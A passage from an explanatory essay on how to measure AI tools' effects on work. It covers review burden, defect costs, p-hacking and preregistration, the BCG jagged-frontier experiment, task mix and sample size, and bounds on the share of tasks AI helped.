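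The study wasn't randomised either, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by studying two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, had an effect of about 23%. Busy periods therefore seem unlikely to explain a rise of 109%, but they could explain more of the 20% rise in releases.

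It isn't clear that people are using the extra software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, yet the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them.

Experienced developers may bear much of the extra reviewing. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied open-source projects owned by Microsoft after the first preview of Copilot in 2021. Copilot supported only some programming languages, which provided a comparison group. Commits rose by 43.5% among the least active contributors, while core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits. Total output alone would not have shown this shift.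 The study is observational and concerns a very early tool, but developers still describe similar problems. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), they blame the number, size and poor quality of AI-assisted submissions, and contributors who don't take responsibility for them.

One response to the review burden is to have AI do the reviewing as well. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer in 2025. People's submissions got through review faster, but the projects also received many more submissions at first. Although people later contributed less, the increase from automated accounts lasted, and those accounts' submissions took longer to review and merge. They conclude that the AI reviewer made each human submission easier to handle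 but added to the maintainers' total work.

Using AI doesn't always make later work on the code harder, and researchers can measure whether it does. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 151 participants, mostly professionals. Some developers added a feature to a web application with or without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting code to new developers, who had to extend it without AI. The new developers took about as long with either kind of code, and the quality of the extended code was similar. Any difference was small and very uncertain. The first group used tools from late 2024, so the result may not hold for code that agents write with little supervision. But the same design would work for testing agents, and for other jobs in which one person builds on another's work.

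### Good drafts that saved no time

A draft that needs few changes can still take a long time to review, as the estimates from GDPval suggested. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three physicians review 24 AI-drafted reports for patients with long-term illnesses. The physicians changed only about 8% of the content and gave the drafts an average rating of 4.86 on a ten-point scale where 5 meant as good as their usual practice. Their average rating for time and effort saved was 4.79, so they didn't feel that the drafts had saved them any.

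Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a physician who is liable for a report has to verify all of it, whether or not the AI made a mistake. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the study had only three physicians and they disagreed. On average, one rated the time and effort as worse than usual, one as the same and one as slightly better. The study also measured time by questionnaire, and workers' impressions can be wrong in either direction. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* finds that many clinicians felt less burdened when AI drafted their replies to patients, although measured time savings were inconsistent.

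A larger and better-controlled study of teaching feedback did record time. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered field experiment with eleven teaching assistants and 2,828 answers on a university machine-learning course. The assistants had to grade every answer, but written comments were optional. After they graded each answer, the experiment randomised whether they saw an AI draft comment, which they could use, edit or ignore.

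The assistants commented on a larger share of answers when a draft was available (10.8 percentage points more). They also spent an average of 10.55 seconds longer per answer at the feedback stage (95% interval roughly 2 to 19 seconds). Measured by time alone, the tool made them slower, but they also gave more feedback. If all the extra time went into the extra comments, each one took about a minute and a half. Whether the extra comments were worth the time depends on how much students learn from them, which the experiment didn't measure.

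Three course experts compared 105 pairs of comments on answers with the same score, without knowing which comment had come from the group with AI drafts. They preferred the AI-assisted comment in 65 pairs and the other in four, mostly because the AI-assisted one was more specific. Students rated the two types of comment almost equally useful. The drafts also provided a check on the grading. For about 4% of the answers with a draft, the assistants said that after seeing it they would have given a lower grade.

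The assistants still had to proofread the drafts, and some stopped reading them when they were busy. Over the semester, the share of comments that used a draft fell from 60% to 34%. A trial that ended after the first homework would have overestimated how much the assistants used the tool over the semester.

### Work that tolerates errors

No single weighting of defects against time saved suits all work. Someone brainstorming product names loses nothing if half the suggestions are useless, and a programmer may not care about flaws in a script that will run once. But a hospital may not accept more wrong doses in exchange for any amount of time saved.

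Lijo agrees and therefore doesn't set one. With a break-even cost of 600 minutes, a designer whose mistakes take five minutes to fix should use the tool, and an auditor whose mistakes lead to lawsuits probably shouldn't. Both can decide from the same published figure, but they need some idea of what their own mistakes cost, which many firms have never worked out.

The objection is stronger when a tool changes the kind of mistake people make. Suppose a tool that drafts letters for a clinic saves three minutes per letter. It prevents spelling mistakes in six letters per hundred and adds wrong doses to two. The defect rate falls by four per hundred, so the tool appears both faster and more accurate. Researchers can avoid this mistake by recording how serious each defect is. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians sorted the errors in AI-written notes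 into omissions, unwanted inclusions, inventions and bias, and rated the harm each could do from 0 to 5. The clinic could then consider wrong doses alone and calculate that the tool breaks even if each one is as bad as losing 150 minutes (3/0.02).

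## How choosing the best-looking number misleads, and what preregistration prevents

A trial that measures time, defects, quality and review burden produces many numbers, and whoever announces the findings has to pick one for the headline. If they pick after seeing the numbers, even a useless tool can look good.

Suppose a vendor tests an assistant that has no effect on anything. The trial has ten unrelated outcomes, such as the time people take on ten different kinds of task. At the usual two-sided 5% level, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better with the tool and a 2.5% chance of looking significantly worse. The chance of at least one false success is therefore

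$$1 - 0.975^{10} \approx 22\%$$

The better-known figure of 40% also counts false harms, which the vendor has no reason to advertise.

The vendor may ignore significance and quote the best of the ten outcomes. If chance errors follow a normal distribution, the best of ten lies on average 1.54 standard errors above zero. METR's trial with experienced developers had a standard error of 0.08 on the logarithm of time, according to *Counting the Bandages*. The best outcome would then be off by 1.54 × 0.08 = 0.123 on average, and since $e^{-0.123} \approx 0.88$, the useless assistant would appear to cut time by about 12%. The table shows how this error grows with the number of outcomes.

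| Unrelated outcomes | Chance of at least one false success | Best outcome, in standard errors | Apparent cut in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 12% | 1.16 | 9% |
| 10 | 22% | 1.54 | 12% |
| 20 | 40% | 1.87 | 14% |
| 50 | 72% | 2.25 | 16% |

Choosing the best-looking number also exaggerates the benefit of a tool that works. If the assistant really cut time by 10% on every kind of task, the best of ten estimates would show a cut of about 20%.

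Real outcomes are usually correlated, so choosing the best-looking one misleads less. For example, people who finish a first draft quickly tend to finish the final deliverable quickly too. If every pair of the ten outcomes has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a false success falls from 22% to about 14%, and the apparent cut in time falls from 12% to about 8%. With a correlation of 1, all ten outcomes show the same result, so choosing among them has no effect.

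Speed and accuracy may be negatively correlated. If chance puts more hurried people in the AI group, that group will look fast and careless. When the AI has no effect, the better of two uncorrelated outcomes averages 0.56 standard errors above zero, but with a correlation of −0.5 it averages 0.69. So a vendor who can headline either speed or accuracy can mislead readers more than one who chooses between two measures of speed.

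### One set of tasks, four slowdowns

Researchers can also choose among ways to analyse a single outcome. In an example from *Quantitative Models of Discounting* (2024), an analyst switches to a different metric, drops two outliers and gets a p-value of 0.03. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. Choosing analyses this way and not reporting the ones that failed is called p-hacking.

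METR's trial shows how much honest choices of analysis can change a result. Lijo analysed its 246 tasks using two summaries of the effect on time, each with and without adjusting for how difficult the developers had expected the tasks to be. Brackets show 95% intervals from a method suited to small groups of workers.

| Summary | Allowing for expected difficulty | Not allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
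| Geometric mean ratio | +19% (0 to +42) | +23% (+1 to +50) |
| Ratio of means | +24% (0 to +53) | +34% (+9 to +64) |

The columns differ because the coin tosses happened to give the AI group somewhat longer tasks, and the adjusted figures correct for this. The figures also vary from row to row because each row measures something different.

Becker and colleagues led with the smallest of the four numbers and also reported the 34%, so they can't have been looking for a dramatic slowdown. But a researcher who wanted one could have published only the 34% without writing anything false.

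They also tried other choices. By the end of the trial, 27 tasks had not gone through review, so nobody knew how much more work they would need. Assuming an extra hour for these tasks in one group and none in the other gives a slowdown of 14% or 23%, depending on which group gets the hour. Restricting the analysis to developers who finished all their no-AI tasks gives 42%. All these figures are slowdowns, which is reassuring about the direction of the result, but a researcher free to choose among them could report a slowdown as low as 14% or as high as 42%.

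### Typical tasks and total hours

The two summaries can even disagree about whether a tool helps. Take an analyst with two short memos and one long report.

| Task | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First memo | 60 | 90 | 1.5 |
| Second memo | 60 | 90 | 1.5 |
| Long report | 600 | 360 | 0.6 |

The geometric mean ratio multiplies the three ratios and takes the cube root, which gives about 1.11. On this summary AI makes the work 11% slower. The ratio of means compares average times, which is the same as comparing totals here:

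$$\frac{90+90+360}{60+60+600} = 0.75$$

On this summary, AI makes the work 25% faster. Both figures are correct, because AI slows the analyst down on most tasks but she still finishes three hours earlier.

The geometric mean gives equal weight to a doubling on a five-minute task and a doubling on a five-hour task. Researchers estimate it when they analyse the logarithms of times, as METR did. One practical advantage is that a single very long task can't dominate the result. Lijo recommends the ratio of means because managers can use it to work out how many hours they would save. This seems right for a firm that pays by the hour, but it matters more that researchers choose a measure before the data arrive.

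In METR's data the gap between the summaries seems to come from unpredictability, and there is little evidence that AI's effect depended on task length. Times with AI varied more around what the forecasts predicted, with a standard deviation of 0.66 on the log scale against 0.60 without AI. Unusually long tasks pull up an average of times more than an average of logarithms. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, the greater spread alone turns a ratio of 1.19 into

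$$1.19 \times e^{(0.66^2 - 0.60^2)/2} \approx 1.23$$

which is most of the way to 1.24. Becker and colleagues defined their estimand as a ratio of averages but estimated it from logarithms. As their appendix explains, the two agree only if the unpredictable part of the times behaves the same way with and without AI.

Neither summary shows how often AI helped. The trial timed each task only once, either with AI or without, and many different patterns of gains and losses would produce the same two sets of times. Suppose half the tasks take two hours without AI and half take four, while with AI half take one hour and half take three. AI may have saved an hour on every task. Or it may have lengthened the two-hour tasks to three hours and cut the four-hour tasks to one, helping on only half. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of METR's tasks. Giving a single figure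 for the share of tasks a tool speeds up, based on a trial like this, therefore requires an added assumption.

### Choosing the reliable tasks

Vendors also like to report how well a model does on the tasks it handles "reliably". *Counting the Bandages* works out what happens if researchers use the same drafts to find these tasks and to score them. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of producing an acceptable draft on every task. Researchers collect ten drafts per task and call a task reliable if at least nine of them pass.

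By luck alone, 26.8% of tasks will have exactly nine good drafts and 10.7% will have ten. So about 38% of tasks earn the label, and their average pass rate is

$$\frac{0.268 \times 0.9 + 0.107 \times 1.0}{0.268 + 0.107} \approx 93\%$$

A firm that let the model work unsupervised on these tasks would expect 7 bad drafts in 100 and get 20. Adding more tasks wouldn't help, because the error comes from using the same drafts to choose the tasks and to score them, so lucky results count twice. Choosing the tasks with one set of drafts and scoring them with another brings the estimated share of good drafts back to 80%. Likewise, a firm that picks its most successful AI users from their first month's results should judge them on their second month's.

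### Corrections for several outcomes

Researchers who want to test several outcomes can require stronger evidence for each. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of outcomes, so with ten outcomes the threshold for each is 0.5%. This keeps the chance of any false result, good or bad, just under 5%. In a trial as precise as METR's, an estimated cut in time would have to be about 20% to count as significant, compared with about 15% for a single outcome. The trial therefore misses more real effects, and one that a single test would detect 80% of the time now has only about a 50% chance of being detected.

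The Holm correction also keeps the chance of any false positive within 5%, but it is less likely than Bonferroni to miss real effects. It puts the p-values in order and compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of outcomes, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. Suppose three outcomes have p-values of 0.012, 0.02 and 0.04. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.0167 for all three, so only the first passes. The Holm thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three pass. Lijo used the Holm correction for the three main tests in the experiment with an AI reviewer.

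Researchers can also name one primary outcome in advance and treat the others as supporting evidence. The primary outcome then needs no correction for multiple comparisons, which is why medical trials usually have only one or two.

A correction makes false successes rarer, but it doesn't shrink the exaggerated estimates that still pass the test. It also requires knowing how many outcomes the researchers examined. A reader who sees one p-value of 0.02 can't correct for nine others that nobody published.

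### What a plan has to fix

A preregistration stops researchers from choosing the best-looking number if it is specific enough. Registering a study often requires little more than announcing it in general terms. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022) distinguish this from an analysis plan, which sets out the hypotheses, outcomes, statistical model and rules for cleaning the data.

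A plan only to "measure the effect of AI on completion time" would have let researchers report any of the four slowdowns in METR's data. A plan that allowed only one would define completion time as the time from starting the task to the last change after review. It would specify an analysis of the logarithm of time, adjusted for the logarithm of the developer's forecast, and give any task still awaiting review the average review time for its group. It would also specify how to handle data from people who never open the AI tool, what counts as a defect, and which subgroups the researchers will compare.

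The plan should also state the sample size and a rule for when to stop. Researchers who test their results at five evenly spaced points in a trial, and stop as soon as one is significant, raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. Choosing when to stop in this way misleads for the same reason as choosing the best-looking outcome. It is also useful to state the smallest effect the trial can reliably detect. Lijo calculates that detecting a 10% slowdown with METR's level of noise would take about 1,350 tasks, so it would be clear before work began that 246 tasks were far too few.

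Public registration also records trials that are never published. If a vendor runs ten trials and publishes only the best, the paper can follow its plan perfectly and the published record will still mislead. The registry shows the other nine trials, but someone has to look for them.

A registered report goes further by changing when the journal decides whether to publish. *Quantitative Models of Discounting* describes how researchers submit the introduction and methods, including the main analysis plan, before they collect any data. If the journal accepts them, it guarantees publication whatever the result. The researchers then have much less reason to find a significant result, and the journal can't reject the paper because its result is dull. Brodeur and colleagues cite evidence from psychology that registered reports more often contain results that fail to support the hypothesis. The drawback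 for trials of AI tools is delay, because a vendor may replace the tool during the review of the methods.

### Whether it works

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All the later trials had registered their outcomes before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

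Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the primary one. Without a primary outcome on record, those 12 could have been reported as successes, giving a success rate of 48%, not far from the earlier period's 57%. This is the best reason to think that registration mattered.

But Kaplan and Irvin say that their before-and-after comparison can't show cause, and other things changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin did find that about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%), which is evidence against the rival explanation that later trials compared treatments with tougher alternatives.

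Registration restrains researchers only if someone compares the paper with the record. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made that comparison in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They counted a changed outcome as correct if the paper disclosed the change, but 58 of the trials still had discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new.

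Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the five journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two published none. The New England Journal of Medicine replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. COMPare didn't establish how many of the changes made a treatment look better, but it cites a systematic review of eight studies that had tried to. That review found that switching favoured significant results in about half the trials. Checking took between one and seven hours per trial, so a journal or a large customer would have the resources to do it.

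Economics provides a more direct comparison, because some researchers register their trials and others don't. Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles reporting randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021, and examined those near the threshold for 5% significance. Unless researchers or journals favour significant results, about as many should fall just above the threshold as just below it, so a surplus just above suggests p-hacking.

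Registration alone made no clear difference. The share of these borderline results that were significant was about two percentage points lower in registered trials than in unregistered ones, with a standard error of nearly three points. But among registered trials, the share was about ten points lower in those with an analysis plan than in those without one. Significant results were 2.1 times as likely as others to be published when there was no plan, and 1.4 times as likely when there was one.

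The first finding may partly reflect a lenient definition, since a trial counted as preregistered if it was registered at any time before it ended. The second may partly reflect who writes plans, since careful researchers might p-hack less even without one. Still, the two findings together fit the idea that preregistration needs a detailed plan to reduce p-hacking. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024), the published version of the study, adds that many registrations have no plan, or one too vague to constrain what researchers do with their data.

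### An AI trial's registration and its paper

Anyone can make the same comparison for some trials of AI-assisted work. In October 2025, German and American researchers registered a trial with apprentices in vocational schools, half of whom would have ChatGPT and half no internet access. The entry, *New Technologies and Productivity* (2025), is public in the American Economic Association's RCT Registry. *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, by Brosch, Langer and colleagues, reports the results.

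| | Registry entry | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | Two IT specialisms and digitalisation clerks | The two IT specialisms |
| Apprentices | 800 planned | 673 |
| Productivity | Completion time and correctness | Share of available points |
| Main subgroups | AI literacy; education and ability | AI literacy; education |

The paper follows much of the plan in the entry. It reports on apprentices' understanding and experience of the tasks, both of which were primary outcomes in the entry, and makes the planned comparison by AI literacy. It differs from the entry in its sample and in the meaning of "productivity". The entry lists completion time first, but the paper's abstract gives no result for time.

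There may be good reasons for this. Each task had a slot of about twenty minutes, and completion time means little for apprentices who use the whole slot without solving the problem. Participants from the third occupation may have been hard to recruit, or another paper may cover them. Readers can't tell from the public entry whether these were the reasons, because the analysis plan isn't public and the field for the smallest detectable effect is blank.

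We can still work out whether selection could explain the main result. Brosch and colleagues found that AI raised scores by 26 to 44 percentage points, depending on the task. With 673 people in two groups of similar size, the standard error of the difference in average scores can't be much above four points, even if every apprentice scored either nothing or full marks. Picking the best of ten unrelated outcomes would therefore add about six points on average. That is too little to explain a gain of 26 points, so the gap between the entry and the paper is no reason to doubt that AI raised scores. The same gap would matter a great deal in a trial that reported a gain of five points, because selection alone could produce that.

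### Vague plans, sensible changes and new tools

A vague plan can give a study credibility it hasn't earned. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), which weighs the case for preregistration in language technology, notes that it leaves plenty of room for p-hacking. It also suggests that a public commitment may make researchers more attached to their idea and more inclined to read the results in its favour. The economics results support the complaint about vague plans, but they also suggest a remedy. A good test of a plan is whether two analysts given only the plan and the data would get the same number. Writing a plan that passes takes time, and Brodeur and colleagues point out that this is hardest for young researchers and those without assistants.

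Researchers who follow a plan too rigidly can also end up doing something silly. In Lijo's experiment, three company names contained an unusual space character, so the AI reviewer's attempts to look them up failed. Lijo fixed the fault, reran the 23 affected trials and kept a record of deviations from the plan. Following the plan exactly would have meant measuring a software bug. The record protects the reader, and it should state when the researchers made a change, why, and whether they had already seen the results. If the original plan produced a result, it also helps to report that alongside the new one.

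Registries can keep part of this record automatically. The AEA RCT Registry shows that researchers moved the start of one survey experiment from November 2025 to January 2026 and reworded its primary outcomes ten days before the new start date. A reader can see both versions and decide whether the change matters. Another entry shows that in December 2024 researchers made public their analysis plan for a trial on learning with generative AI.

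Preregistering a plan doesn't forbid researchers from looking at other outcomes. This freedom matters most for AI tools, because nobody knew in advance how people would use coding agents, and a researcher who looked only at planned outcomes might have missed the way workers take on projects they would never have attempted by hand. *Quantitative Models of Discounting* advises analysts to plan the primary analysis and then go on exploring, because data may hold insights nobody anticipated. Brodeur and colleagues found less sign of p-hacking in trials whose registrations discussed statistical power, and told readers to treat the result as exploratory because it wasn't in their own plan.

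The label means that the finding needs to be tested on new data. For example, the apparent benefit of long practice with Cursor in METR's trial disappeared once the data included one more developer. Researchers who can't afford a second trial can set aside half of their tasks at the start, explore the other half, and test whatever they find on the half they set aside.

Preregistration doesn't fix a poorly chosen outcome measure. A vendor could register time to first draft as the only outcome and follow the plan exactly, and the result would still leave out the time spent checking and repairing the draft.

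## Gains on some tasks and losses on others

A vendor can preregister a sensible outcome, report it faithfully and still mislead a buyer, because the result is an average over the tasks in the trial and the buyer's staff may do different work. An average saving of 20% could mean 20% on every task, or large savings on letters and losses on research.

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, found gains and losses among people in the same job. They ran a preregistered experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), using the April 2023 version of GPT-4. Each consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do a similar task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts.

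### A new shoe and a brand to invest in

About half of the consultants (385) had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and answer up to 18 questions about it, from listing ideas to drafting a press release. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts on this assignment.

The other 373 consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers wanted a task that consultants would do well but GPT-4 would get wrong without a lot of guidance, so they adapted the kind of case BCG uses in job interviews. It came with a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes changed the answer, and GPT-4 drew the wrong conclusion even when it had both.

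| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: share of questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last question | 83.7 | 60.6 | 64.9 |
| Brand: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand: minutes taken | 37.7 | 30.9 | 26.2 |
| Brand: coherence and persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

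AI improved every outcome on the shoe assignment, but the size of the quality gain depended on who graded the work and what they graded. The gain was 30% to 34% on the main quality score and 12% to 14% when design students rated each shoe idea separately for creativity. When design experts graded all 18 questions, the gain was slightly larger than in the main analysis.

On the brand case, AI made the consultants faster but more often wrong. The paper's abstract describes them as "19% less likely" to be correct, but the difference was 19 percentage points, or 23% of the control group's score. The group with prompt training did worst, though the gap between it and the other AI group could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08). The same training had slightly improved the shoe answers.

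The last row of the table shows why the choice of outcome measure matters. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even among recommendations that were wrong. If the researchers had measured only this kind of quality, they would have reported a gain of 18% to 25% on the case where AI did harm.

The researchers tested and revised both assignments several times before the experiment, so they chose the task that showed a loss before they saw the results. But readers have to rely on the paper for this, because the preregistration didn't describe the tasks in detail. The trial included only one such task, which the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would fail, so it can't show how common such tasks are in consulting.

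### What a wrong recommendation can cost

With prompt training, AI saved 11.5 minutes per brand case and added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred. *Counting the Bandages* uses these figures to work out the break-even defect cost, the later cost of one defect at which the time saved is exactly used up:

$$\frac{37.7 - 26.2}{0.845 - 0.600} \approx 47 \text{ minutes}$$

The figure for GPT-4 without the training is about 49 minutes. Both the time saved and the extra errors are uncertain, so the true figure for the trained group could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 90 minutes.

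A consultant without AI needed about 38 minutes for the case. AI was therefore worth using only if dealing with a wrong recommendation took at most about 47 minutes, nine more than redoing the case. It might take that little time if a manager spotted the mistake the same afternoon, but not if a client had already invested in the wrong brand.

The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues think they relied on it too heavily. Lijo points out that the data also fit another explanation. No real company was going to act on the advice, so a consultant who knew that GPT-4 might be wrong could have decided that careful checking wasn't worth the effort. The consultants did have something at stake, since the top 20% got a favourable report to their supervisors and the bottom 5% lost a credit that counted towards their bonus. Researchers could separate the two explanations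 by varying the stakes, or by telling some participants how often the AI gets such cases wrong.

### Hard for people, easy for AI

The brand case was no harder than usual for a consultant. Dell'Acqua and colleagues use the term "jagged frontier" for the boundary between what AI handles well and what it doesn't, because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on different sides of it.

The reverse happened in the trial with 673 German IT apprentices. Brosch and colleagues gave each apprentice one task from the curriculum and two that deliberately went beyond it, the kind a junior software or network engineer would do. ChatGPT raised scores by 44 percentage points on the curriculum task and by 26 to 31 points on the two advanced tasks. Part of the gain came from apprentices attempting work they would otherwise have left blank.

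After each task, the apprentices answered four questions about the material without AI, and those who had used ChatGPT understood it at least as well as the others. The control group had no internet access, as in the apprentices' official exams, so some of the gain may have come from being able to look things up.

These results are consistent with the loss on the brand case, because Brosch and colleagues chose tasks too advanced for the apprentices' training, whereas Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose one too difficult for GPT-4. A firm that decides where to allow AI by how hard its staff find the work could easily stop them using it where it would help most.

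The tasks on which AI saves time can differ between workers. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), a randomised experiment, found that product managers saved time with AI on the less complex design tasks, while designers saved time only on the most complex one. AI can also increase speed but reduce quality. The BCG consultants were faster with AI on both assignments but produced worse work on one, so someone who had only timed them would have recommended AI for both.

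*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combines 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI agents did most of the searching, reading and data extraction for the analysis. On average, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. But about 93% of the variation among the results came from real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular use.

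The strongest predictor of a gain was whether AI or people did better alone. People gained a lot from AI where it was better, but not where they were. This fits the brand case, where GPT-4 was wrong and most unaided consultants were right. Across the 171 results that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the predictors as hypotheses, since experiments that differ in one respect usually differ in others too.

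### How the mix of tasks makes the headline

Suppose an assistant cuts the time for drafting by 40% but lengthens fact-finding by 20%, because workers have to chase up sources that turn out to be wrong. If drafting takes up a share $w$ of unaided working time and fact-finding takes up the rest, the overall saving is

$$0.4w - 0.2(1 - w) = 0.6w - 0.2$$

| Drafting / fact-finding | Saving if staff use AI for everything | Saving if they use it only for drafting |
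|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 28% | 32% |
| 50% / 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 33% / 67% | 0% | 13% |
| 20% / 80% | −8% | 8% |

A vendor could truthfully announce a 28% saving from a trial that was mostly drafting, while a critic could truthfully announce an 8% loss from a trial of the same assistant that was mostly fact-finding. If researchers report the effects on drafting and fact-finding separately, a firm that knows how its staff spend their time can work out its own figure.

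The weights have to be shares of time, not numbers of tasks. If a researcher writes ten half-hour drafts and does five three-hour searches, drafts make up two-thirds of her tasks but only a quarter of her twenty hours, so with the assistant she would need 21 hours.

The right-hand column shows how much a firm can gain by using AI selectively. In the bottom row, dropping the assistant for fact-finding turns a loss of 8% into a saving of 8%. A firm can only make this gain if its workers can tell which tasks to do without AI. Drafting and fact-finding are easy to tell apart, but the consultants had no sign from the brand case that GPT-4 would get it wrong.

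In such a mix, correcting errors can take more time than AI saves. On the shoe assignment, consultants with GPT-4 and prompt training reached the last question about 19 minutes sooner. If a wrong recommendation takes ten hours to correct, using AI adds about 136 minutes to the average brand case, even after subtracting the 11.5 minutes it saves. So if more than about one assignment in eight is like the brand case, consultants who use AI for everything lose time overall. This calculation ignores the better quality of the shoe answers, which a firm might value more than the time.

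### Why these differences need bigger trials

To find out whether AI helps more with drafting than with fact-finding, researchers have to estimate its effect on each and subtract one estimate from the other. If the tasks are split evenly, each estimate uses half the data, so its variance (the square of its standard error) is twice that of the overall average effect. Subtracting the estimates adds their variances, so the difference has four times the variance of the average effect. Researchers therefore need about four times as many tasks to detect a difference as to detect an average effect of the same size.

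A trial as noisy as METR's in early 2025 would need about 1,350 tasks to detect an average slowdown of 10%, but about 5,400 to detect a 10% difference in AI's effect between two equally common kinds of task. METR had 246 tasks, so its trial had a good chance of detecting such a difference only if it was larger than 50%.

To detect a difference in AI's effect between two kinds of task, a trial needs four times the sample required to detect the average effect, if the tasks are evenly split and the difference is as large as the average effect. If fact-finding makes up only a fifth of the tasks, the trial needs about six times the sample. The difference is often smaller than the average effect, and if it is half as large, an evenly split trial needs sixteen times the sample.

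Researchers with small trials often compare the significance of two effects instead of testing the difference between them. Suppose a trial finds a saving of 20% on drafting and 12% on fact-finding, each with a standard error of eight points. The first is significant and the second isn't, so the researchers report that AI helps with drafting but not with fact-finding. But the difference between the two savings is eight points, with a standard error of about eleven, which is very weak evidence that they differ.

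A trial needs fewer participants if each of them does both kinds of task, either always with AI or always without it. Comparing each person's two results removes much of the variation due to some people being faster than others. If a person's results on the two kinds of task have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a difference between AI's effects on them takes only about a third more people than detecting an equally large average effect. *The impact of generative AI on productivity in knowledge work*, a trial that a researcher at Ghent University registered for summer 2026, uses this design. All participants do the same four tasks, in writing, information synthesis, creativity and data interpretation, and the researchers record time and quality for each.

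### The share of tasks that AI helped with

In METR's trial, AI helped on somewhere between 3% and 82% of tasks. These limits come from comparing the share of tasks that developers finished within a given time with and without AI.

Suppose developers finish 60% of tasks within two hours without AI, but only 42% with it. Then at least 18% of tasks must take less than two hours without AI and more than two hours with it. AI slowed those tasks down, so it can have helped with at most 82%. If the AI group is ahead at some other cut-off, the same reasoning gives a minimum for the share it helped with. Write $F_A(t)$ for the share of tasks finished within time $t$ with AI, and $F_B(t)$ for the share without it. Trying every cut-off gives

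$$\max_t\,[F_A(t) - F_B(t)] \;\le\; \text{share helped} \;\le\; 1 - \max_t\,[F_B(t) - F_A(t)]$$

Lijo divided each time in METR's data by the developer's forecast, then calculated these limits, known as Makarov bounds. More tasks would make the two limits more precise but wouldn't close the gap between them, because how long each task would have taken under the other condition would still be unknown.

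The same reasoning is more informative for the brand case. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants were right, compared with 60% of those who had GPT-4 and prompt training. At least 24.5% of consultants must therefore have been right on their own but wrong with AI. The figure can be at most 40%, the share who were wrong with AI. At most 15.5% would have been wrong on their own but right with AI, because the rest would have been right anyway.

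There is reason to doubt claims about how many people or tasks a tool helped. In its own account of the experiment, BCG reported a 40% performance gain on the shoe assignment, higher than the figure in the journal article, and said that around 90% of the consultants improved. But none of them did the shoe assignment both with and without AI. They had done a baseline task without it, but that task was about a new drink, so any improvement between the two could also reflect practice or an easier assignment.

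When many people do the same task, researchers can estimate the average effect for that task, then count how many tasks have a positive average. Such a task may still go worse for some people. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) uses a survey to estimate savings on 140 of 156 kinds of task and losses on ten, including physical coordination and handling complaints. But the average saving across all 156 was only 1.9%, and a kind of task needed only 30 respondents to be included, so some of the small gains may be losses.

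### A table with every result in it

A trial with four kinds of task and three outcomes has twelve results. All of them belong in a table with a row for each planned kind of task and a column for each planned outcome.

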